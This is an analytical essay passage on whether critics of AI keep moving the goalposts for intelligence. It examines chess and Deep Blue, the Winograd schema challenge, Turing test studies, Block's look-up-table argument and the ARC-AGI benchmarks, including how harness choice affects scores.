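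Bender's attitude to the goal itself seems to have changed. In 2020 she and Koller called humanlike language understanding a "grand challenge" of AI and thought that large language models might become important components of the solution. They wanted researchers to work in the right direction. In her 2026 slides, one meaning of "AI" is an ideology that automating intelligence is possible and valuable. People may change their minds about what is worth building, and she had other reasons, including the treatment of workers who label data. But the 2020 paper explains more about what a machine would have to do to satisfy her.

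The same slides criticise the Nature comment under a heading about using disabled people's experiences to assert the humanity of AI. Bender had already made this objection to a December 2021 blog post in which Agüera y Arcas compared language models to deafblind people. She thinks such comparisons dehumanise people by likening them to something plainly not human. Her objection is a good reason to choose examples carefully, but it doesn't address the argument about what intelligence requires.

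Melanie Mitchell takes a position between Bender's and that of Chen and his colleagues. She accepts that the models have real and sometimes astonishing skills, and that language contains an enormous amount of information about the world. But she doubts that they understand it as people do, because their errors are too strange. She concludes that if the systems have models of the world, "those internal models are not like ours". Her view, unlike the claim that a model merely parrots, is compatible with both the Othello board and the nonsensical law of gravity.

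Mitchell also takes seriously the idea that chatbots are not individual minds. Some scholars class them with writing, libraries and markets, as technologies that give people access to what others have learned. On that view, giving a chatbot an IQ test makes as little sense as giving one to a library. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions about history better than one that proves a new theorem.

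Mitchell's most useful proposal is that AI researchers borrow a method from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't ask their subjects what they understand, so they design experiments that rule out simpler explanations. Mitchell recalls a network that was very accurate at telling cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors more often measure the lesions that worry them. The accuracy score didn't show this, so someone had to think of the ruler and check.

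## Chess, Winograd schemas and the Turing test

People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts usually have older tests in mind than coloured grids or stacked blocks. They say sceptics first claimed that a machine would need real intelligence to win at chess, then to understand ordinary sentences, then to pass for a person in conversation, and asked for something else each time a machine succeeded. This account doesn't distinguish between individual sceptics. But for each test, a few named people wrote down what success would mean before any machine came close, so we can compare those statements with what they or others said afterwards.

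### What people expected of a chess machine

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer might play chess. He argued that because people generally thought good play required thinking, a successful program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were more hopeful. They thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity.

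The word "seem" made their claim tentative. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more definite in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter wrote that some programs might beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than chess programs. He added that one of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

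Hofstadter called this a personal opinion that might well change. It is still a strong claim, because it implies that any machine able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent.

Others never accepted it. Ernest Davis recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he admits that hindsight may have distorted his memory. Before any computer had won a match against a world champion, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that a program beating a grandmaster was about as interesting as a bulldozer winning an Olympic weightlifting competition.

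### How Deep Blue won, and what people said next

IBM's Deep Blue played chess by looking ahead. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. A formula scores the position at the end of each sequence, based on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, to find the current move that leads to the best score.

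A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead four moves by each side means considering

$$35^8 \approx 2 \times 10^{12}$$

positions. Deep Blue had hundreds of chips designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second, but this would still have taken it three hours. It saved most of the work by skipping lines that could not matter. If one reply already shows that a move is worse than another move the program has found, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, this cuts the two trillion positions to about three million.

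World champion Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue in February 1996 but lost the May 1997 rematch to an improved version, 3½ to 2½.

Davis wrote his review between the two matches. He thought events had already "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction, because a machine that could beat almost anyone at chess could not talk about poetry. It could not even say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Yet Davis also thought the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak, and this power of abstraction was what Hofstadter's book was really about. Davis added that the point would stand even if the next version won. He may have been right about abstraction, but if his point would stand whoever won, the result of a chess match could not be evidence for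 it.

Hofstadter quickly changed his mind about chess, telling the New York Times in 1996 that he used to think it required thought and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Longreads' later profile, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, quotes him as asking, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", because its success explained nothing about how people play. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed beating Kasparov among the "unreachable goals" whose achievement had given him pause.

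Hofstadter did move the goalposts, since he dropped a criterion after a machine had more or less met it. He had predicted that the winner would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so he had little choice but to drop the criterion. "So what?" is harder to defend than his earlier admission, because in 1979 he would have thought such a victory told us a great deal.

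### A test made of pronouns

Chess was an odd test of general intelligence, because most people play it badly. The next test, the Winograd schema, used a skill that nearly everyone exercises without noticing, which is working out what a pronoun refers to.

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader cannot use it to work out which group is meant. The reader seems to need some knowledge about people, such as that officials may refuse a permit when they fear violence or when the applicants advocate it.

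Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed in 2010 to turn such pairs into a replacement for the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is an insiders' history of the effort. Davis wrote most of the original sentences, at about three pairs an hour. Another co-author is Gary Marcus, the sceptic who later disputed that AGI had arrived.

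Levesque ruled out pairs that were too easy. He rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also rejected a sentence in which either a racing car or a school bus was going "fast", since that word often appears near "racing car". A system would be given only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the nearer noun would be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it would average 50%, while people would score close to 100%.

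Kocijan and colleagues recall that the creators of the Winograd schema test assumed a system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could also act intelligently in the way Turing had described. The creators thus came close to offering a sufficient criterion for intelligence.

Several colleagues doubted this from the start. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the creators whether a system's success on the challenge would be enough to convince them that it was intelligent.

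### From 58% to 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Good schemas were scarce, so the organisers began with 60 pronoun problems that were easier to find, many of them from children's books. The best of the six programs answered 35 correctly (58%). If every problem had offered two choices, a random guesser would have done at least that well about one time in eight, and the best of six random guessers would have done so slightly more than half the time.

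Three years later, large language models had nearly solved the original schemas. A model trained to fill in missing words can put each noun in the pronoun's place and compare how probable the resulting sentences are. People score around 95% on a standard set of 273 sentences. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan got 72.5% by training such a model further on similar problems. That November, another team reached 90.1% with the help of a new collection of about 44,000 sentences written by online workers.

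Kocijan and colleagues accept that systems have largely overcome the Winograd schema challenge, but think it turned out to be a poor test of common sense. One reason is that some sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so word association gives the answer. A team that checked the 273 sentences found 37 like this.

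These flaws can't explain much of the score. A system that scored 90.1% got 246 sentences right. Even if it got all 37 flawed ones right by association, it still solved 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed the models' high scores to lax scoring, remaining clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the huge training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models did significantly worse. Scoring matters because a system can get one sentence of a pair right for a bad reason. For example, a program that always picks the nearer noun gets half of all sentences right but never both sentences of a pair.

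The complaint about training data is fair if a model had seen the schemas themselves, because its score would then mean little. But if it had picked up facts about roofs and suitcases from ordinary text, it had learned something about the world by reading, which is how people learn much of what they know.

Most importantly, the creators admit they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to solve these sentences, a machine would have to do the same. They also concede that the sentences covered only a little of common sense. For example, only one schema dealt with what people know about each other's beliefs, and hardly any dealt with crafts or farming.

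This is the best documented case so far of people dropping a criterion because a machine had met it. The creators were also unusually honest about it. They put the word "defeat" in their title, printed the warnings they had ignored, and stated that both of their assumptions were false. Hofstadter and the others had made the same objections years before any system succeeded, so the objections were not invented to deny machines credit.

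The creators have been less clear about what would satisfy them next. They doubt that any set of short, similar questions could test common sense, and suggest longer tasks, such as giving free-form answers about a long document or following spoken or written instructions for a new task. GPT-4, released soon afterwards, could do both to a considerable extent, but they had not said these tasks would be sufficient either. They also wrote that the abilities of systems like ChatGPT, "even if consistent", would not prove that artificially intelligent agents exist. Marcus's definition of AGI, which asks for humanlike resourcefulness and reliability, is more useful because a system could in principle meet it.

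### What Turing asked for

Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test because he thought it was too easy to game. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is simply a person.

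The interrogator can ask about anything. In one of Turing's sample questions, the player has to add 34957 and 70764. It pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but the interrogator would recognize a machine that added instantly and perfectly.

Turing saw that the game was unfair to machines, which might fail it because they think in a way very different from ours. But he wrote that if a machine did play it satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". Passing is therefore enough, though a machine that fails might still be able to think.

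It is less clear what passing the Turing test shows. Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered the imitation game as a substitute. Rapaport (2026) concludes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the game was a way to consider how we judge a machine and was never meant to detect an inner property called intelligence. People who treat the test as proof of intelligence claim more for it than Turing did.

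Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Many people have since read this prediction as a pass mark, under which a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges.

That interpretation led to the first widely reported "pass". In June 2014, at a University of Reading event at the Royal Society in London, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

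Goostman had not passed by the standard of Turing's actual question, because two-thirds of the judges had recognised it as a program. The organisers did not lower the 30% pass mark for Goostman, since they had already used it at an earlier contest, but it was too low from the start. Kocijan and colleagues call the program "clearly non-intelligent" and give its victory as an example of what was wrong with the Turing test.

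### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run much more careful tests. Their comparison group includes ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitates a psychotherapist by looking for keywords. A user who mentions their father may get a question about what else comes to mind when they think of him.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) tested GPT-4 with various instructions on a public website. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which each judge talked for five minutes to one partner, either a person or a program. Both tests were simpler than Turing's game, in which the interrogator compares two players.

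In 2025, Jones and Bergen ran the full version of the Turing test with 126 students and 158 people recruited from an online platform. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that each judge chatted with two hidden partners at the same time, then had to decide which was the person. The conversations lasted up to five minutes, and half had eight messages or fewer.

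| Test | Best GPT model | People | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public website | GPT-4: 49.7% | 66% | 22% |
| 2024, one partner at a time | GPT-4: 54% | 67% | 22% |
| 2025, two partners at once | GPT-4.5: 73% | 27% | 23% |

The figures show how often judges thought each kind of partner was human. In the last row, judges had to choose whether the model or the person was the human, so the two shares add up to 100%. A score of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B got 56%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

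GPT-4.5 therefore met Turing's criterion as written. It performed much better than he forecast in 1950, though about 25 years later than he expected. His storage estimate was less accurate. He thought about a billion bits would be enough, but LLaMa's 405 billion weights take up about 6,500 times as much at the usual 16 bits each.

It is unclear how much this result reflects intelligence. GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a young introvert who used slang and knew internet culture. Without this persona, its score fell to 36%, although its weights, and so presumably its intelligence, were the same. Playing a character convincingly is an ability in itself, but the difference shows how much the score depended on the model's manner.

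ELIZA's results are an even bigger problem for the test. In 2023 it slightly outscored GPT-3.5, which got 20%, and in 2025 it scored about the same as GPT-4o without a persona. A sensible measure of intelligence would rank both models above a program that matches keywords. The judges were evidently looking for something else, and in the 2023 study they said they relied mainly on linguistic style (35% of decisions) and social and emotional traits (27%). Jones and Bergen concluded that intelligence in the narrow sense is not enough to pass.

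A sceptic may want longer conversations and judges who know how to expose a machine. Rapaport uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and notes that language models have convinced the general public but not most of the experts who probe them. Expert judges would make the test more informative, but also harder than the one Turing proposed. He wanted an average interrogator and later specified a jury that "should not be expert about machines". Anyone who accepted his version as sufficient and now insists on experts has raised the standard.

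The tests have also spread beyond conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, using 72,191 tests with human and AI judges. Three of the tasks involved vision, namely estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look. Such tests suit models like GPT-4V better than typed conversation does, but they still measure resemblance to people, so a system that saw more accurately than we do could fail.

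### The machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Philosophers had denied that passing would be enough long before a machine could do it. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, mentioned one reason in passing in 1956. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, developed it into a full argument in 1981:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. There is therefore a finite number of possible one-hour typed conversations.
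2. In principle, a large team could list every conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep the answers consistent, the team might write them as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine could store this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it looks for a conversation that matches everything so far.
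4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything and could pass a one-hour Turing test.
5. But it only looks things up. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its answers belongs to the people who wrote them.

Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot make a system intelligent, because it also matters how the system produces the behaviour. He did not require a machine to work like a human brain, and he allowed that Martians with very different mental processes could be fully intelligent. But he did not count a system as intelligent if it only looked up its answers in a list.

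Block also anticipated the charge of moving the goalposts. He imagines a critic objecting that we normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs, so Block must be giving the word a new meaning. Block replies with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn this, we can stop admiring his play without redefining intelligence, because the ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for performances that merely copy someone else's.

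This is a good defence of anyone who rejects a result after discovering how a machine got it, provided the method resembles Jones's trick. Deep Blue's designers had given it a method that worked only for chess, so learning how it won was a reason to treat its victory as weaker evidence of general intelligence, even though it was not copying Kasparov.

The obvious objection to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that each sentence has ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible sequences of two sentences is then

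$$(10{,}000^{10})^2 = 10^{80}$$

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences are nonsense. But if only one sentence in a trillion trillion made sense, five sentences would be enough to reach the same number.

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, builds on this and introduces his argument that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test. If he is right, a pass is good evidence that a machine is doing more than looking up answers. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami also criticises Block, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, rather than its inner processes. Block had already discussed one example, that a finished list couldn't answer a question about the latest news. He replied that ignorance of the news is not stupidity,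 and that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe.

Tim Maudlin, who used the look-up table to argue against the claim that AGI had arrived, thinks its size is irrelevant. In his view, the example shows that a system can produce sensible output without being intelligent, and how large such a system must be is a separate question. He told readers of Daily Nous that language models are proof that it can be smaller than the visible universe.

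That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the claim in dispute, and Block's argument doesn't establish it. LLaMa's weights take up about 6.5 trillion bits, too few to hold anything like his table, so it must work out most of its replies in some other way. Whether this counts as intelligence depends on what researchers find inside the networks, and some small ones do learn general procedures. Block wrote that an intelligent system needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles for learning and solving problems, but admitted that he could not say exactly what it was.

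A critic who held Block's view in 1981 can say in 2026 that GPT-4.5's 73% score proves nothing about intelligence without changing position. Turing died in 1954, so we can't know what he would have made of the result.

### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in 1979 that whenever someone worked out how to make a computer do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler quipped that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Researchers call this pattern the AI effect. Hofstadter printed a version of Tesler's remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the same book that contains his prediction about chess, and he reacted as the remark describes when that prediction failed.

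Turing had offered an explanation in 1948, in a passage that Rapaport quotes. He wrote that if we can explain and predict an object's behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one person may call a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. This explanation fits Deep Blue well but language models less well, because even their developers can't explain most of what the models do.

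The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in 2023, in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first asked people how far humans and AI possessed each of 20 human traits. People rated humans higher on every trait. The gap was small for "shared" traits, such as using logic or language, and large for "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality or moral sense.

In the main test, as Stanford GSB describes it, about 800 people were split into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. The AI group rated the distinctive traits as more essential than the tree group did.

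Participants were randomly assigned an article to read, so the result is good evidence that news about AI can change what readers emphasise. But they rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligent. Someone may think that morality is central to humanity and that a chess program is intelligent. The result also concerns traits that machines seem to lack, whereas Tesler's quip is about people downgrading abilities that machines have gained.

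Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest work, *AI-induced dehumanization*, suggests that learning about AI can shift people's view of humanity in either direction. People who saw social and emotional abilities in a machine credited it with a more humanlike mind, and then judged actual people to be less human. In one study this reversed when the machine had abilities that no human could have, and people seemed more human by contrast.

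The effect may also fade. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers ask whether people who use AI tools every day still feel threatened by advances in AI, and whether everyone will eventually get used to them. More than a billion people now use AI, so readers today may react differently from readers in 2023.

None of these experiments tested AI researchers. Experts may well have the same bias, but they may also have reasons that ordinary readers lack, such as the discovery that 37 of the Winograd sentences broke Levesque's rules. To find out how common the bias is among researchers, someone would have to ask many of them which achievements they would accept as sufficient, then ask the same people again once a machine had one of those abilities.

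## The ARC puzzles and their three versions

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to resist memorisation, and he and his colleagues have since released two new versions as machines caught up. He also explained in writing, more than once, what a high score would mean, so readers can compare what he said before and after machines passed the test.

### Skill divided by what it cost to learn

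Chollet turned his definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, into a formula. In simplified symbols, it is

$$\text{Intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{S \times D}{P + E}$$

S is the skill the system ends up with. P is its prior knowledge, or how much of the solution it had before learning. E is its experience, counting only information that is useful for the task and new to the system. D is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the test requires something that the training did not. The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that people value more.

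Chollet illustrates D with labelled points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. D is above zero because the simplest solution to the training examples fails on the test.

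A system with a lower score can be the more intelligent one. In this example with invented numbers, two systems learn the same new game:

| | Score (S) | Difficulty (D) | Prior knowledge (P) | Experience (E) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 30 |
| System B | 60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75 |

A plays better, but its designers built in half the solution and it practised far more. B got two-thirds of A's score from less than a third of the information. Chollet adds that a comparison means little if the systems end up at very different levels of skill. A fairer comparison would pick a score both can reach, such as 60, and measure how much information each needed to reach it. If A needed an experience of 0.6, its result would be 27, and B would still be well ahead.

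Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because Chollet defines D, P and E by the length of the shortest possible programs, as Legg and Hutter did with K. The measure also has no pass mark. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet would partly agree, since he wrote that he was not offering the "one true" definition.

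ARC is Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. It is designed to hold P and E roughly equal for everyone, so that differences in score reflect efficiency. The coloured-grid puzzles require only knowledge he believed people are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Everyone gets the same few examples of each rule. He wrote 1,000 puzzles, nearly all with different rules, and kept 200 of them private so that developers could not solve them in advance and build the answers into their systems.

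### The first version and o3

Early language models did very badly on ARC, as Chollet had expected. A model from OpenAI then made most of the remaining progress in one step. The table covers all three versions, which now have the name ARC-AGI:

| Version and launch | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2019 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| | GPT-4 | near 0% | |
| | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | |
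| | o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 a puzzle |
| | o3 preview with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | $4,560 a puzzle |
| | GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | o3 as released, April 2025 | 3% at most | |
| | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| | Poetiq's system using Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | 54% | $30 a puzzle |
| | GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 95.8% | |
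| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Leading AI at launch | 0.26% | |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter, September 2026 | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| | GPT-6.2, provider adapter, November 2026 | 100% | |

Chollet reported the o3 results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit he and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. He called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone would have to revise their intuitions about AI. In his view, earlier models fetched a stored routine that matched the prompt, so they failed when no routine fitted. He guessed that o3 instead searched through many possible chains of reasoning, which let it put together a new routine for a new puzzle.

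o3's search was expensive, with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the costlier run. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The published costs for o3 are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised twice as OpenAI's prices became clearer.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argues that its score cannot be compared with those of models that had not practised, and that o3 did not decide to practise by itself. "Cheated" is too strong, because Chollet's 2019 rules allow anyone to use the training puzzles. But he had not expected practice to help people, so if o3 depended on it, the practice counts as extra experience and lowers o3's intelligence by his measure. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the practice, so nobody could say how much it helped.

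o3 was not the only sign that the puzzles were wearing out. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached about 50% years earlier, and a combination of cheap competition entries could now score 81% on the private puzzles. Nobody thought that those programs were generally intelligent. Chollet had warned in 2019 that ARC might have shortcuts of this kind and had planned public competitions to find them.

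### The same puzzles, made harder

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced the second version, which kept the grid format but was designed as a finer measure of more complex reasoning. Chollet had predicted that o3 would score below 30% on it even with a lot of computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) shows that OpenAI's public release of o3, a different model from the preview, scored no higher than 3% at the low and medium settings.

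The puzzles were also harder for people, though ARC Prize's summaries make this easy to miss. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private puzzles. For the second version, ARC Prize gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve 100% of these puzzles only in the sense that at least two testers solved each one. A puzzle that eight of ten testers failed could still have qualified.

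Models reached high scores on the second version much sooner than on the first. ARC Prize's results page lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, less than 15 months after the launch. Much smaller systems also improved. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which requires entrants to work offline on limited hardware, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

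Since o3, ARC Prize has required costs to be reported alongside scores, on the principle that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than 1,000-fold in efficiency. In an extreme case, AlexNot, a program with no neural network, scored 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

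However, Chollet's formula measures efficiency only in terms of information, not money, so a high price alone is no reason to call a system unintelligent by his original measure. A model could be very expensive and still learn from few examples. AlexNot is extremely cheap to run, but its developers built in ways of recognising patterns, which would raise its P. Chollet did mention computing and energy in 2019 as things that others might add to the formula, so ARC Prize did not invent the requirement to discredit o3.

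### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games, each with several levels. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things and watching what happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the benchmark tests: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning how to reach them.

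The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions they use. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's formula than the grids were, because each action gives the player some experience. A player who needs 200 moves to work out what a button does has learned less efficiently than one who needs 20.

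At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and leading AI 0.26%. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a system that could refute mathematical conjectures. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, amid declarations that AGI had arrived. It scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connected it to the games.

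At its highest effort setting in the more favourable set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human median includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games, and acknowledged that Astra's results had proved this wrong.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game with moving parts, a plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is a part's colour. Astra probably could not have written such plans, and carried them out in so few moves, without working out how the game operates.

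### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between requests. The "provider adapter" uses features supplied by the model's developer. For Astra, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company described a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official harness. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra and reported results for other models show the same effect:

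| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

For Astra, the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. It did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The ranking of models can also depend on the harness, as Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one but GPT-6.2 beats it with the adapter.

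The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. Tripling GPT-5.6's 7.8% would give only about 23%, so settings like these cannot explain Astra's 99.9% without a much better model. But the standard score doesn't measure the model alone either. The same model that scored 62.7% could solve nearly every game when it had access to its earlier work, so many of its failures must have come from losing track of what it had already learned.

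Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model on the standard harness carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The adapter brings the test closer to the conditions that people had. But a player who chooses well what to write down should lose little by forgetting the rest, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, though it is more than ARC Prize asked of its human testers.

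Chollet's formula suggests a way to tell a fair harness from an unfair one. Whatever developers build in for a task counts as prior knowledge, so a general-purpose memory should count very little against a system, while software designed around the test should count more. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, which used an open model and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, with separate procedures for each. For the grids, several agents wrote and tested programs, and another agent revised their answers. For the games, agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The scores are good evidence of what a carefully engineered system can do, but they presumably reflect some of Frieder's own intelligence as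 well as the system's.

ARC Prize makes a similar distinction for a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad. Such combined systems matter most for judging what AI can do in practice. Whether a model like Astra is itself intelligent is better judged by its scores in set-ups where the surrounding software provides memory but the model has to come up with the ideas.

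### What Chollet said a pass would mean

The best evidence that Chollet moved the goalposts is in his original paper. He wrote that a human-level ARC solver could learn from a few demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He also thought the solver's scope would be close to that of human cognition. Such a machine would be an AGI by many definitions, so he came close to calling ARC a sufficient criterion for AGI.

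But he immediately called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might be completely wrong, comparing them to Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. He also described ARC as a work in progress and listed its weaknesses. If someone publishes a guess, says how it might fail and later drops it, they have made a bad guess. Hofstadter's prediction about chess was much more definite.

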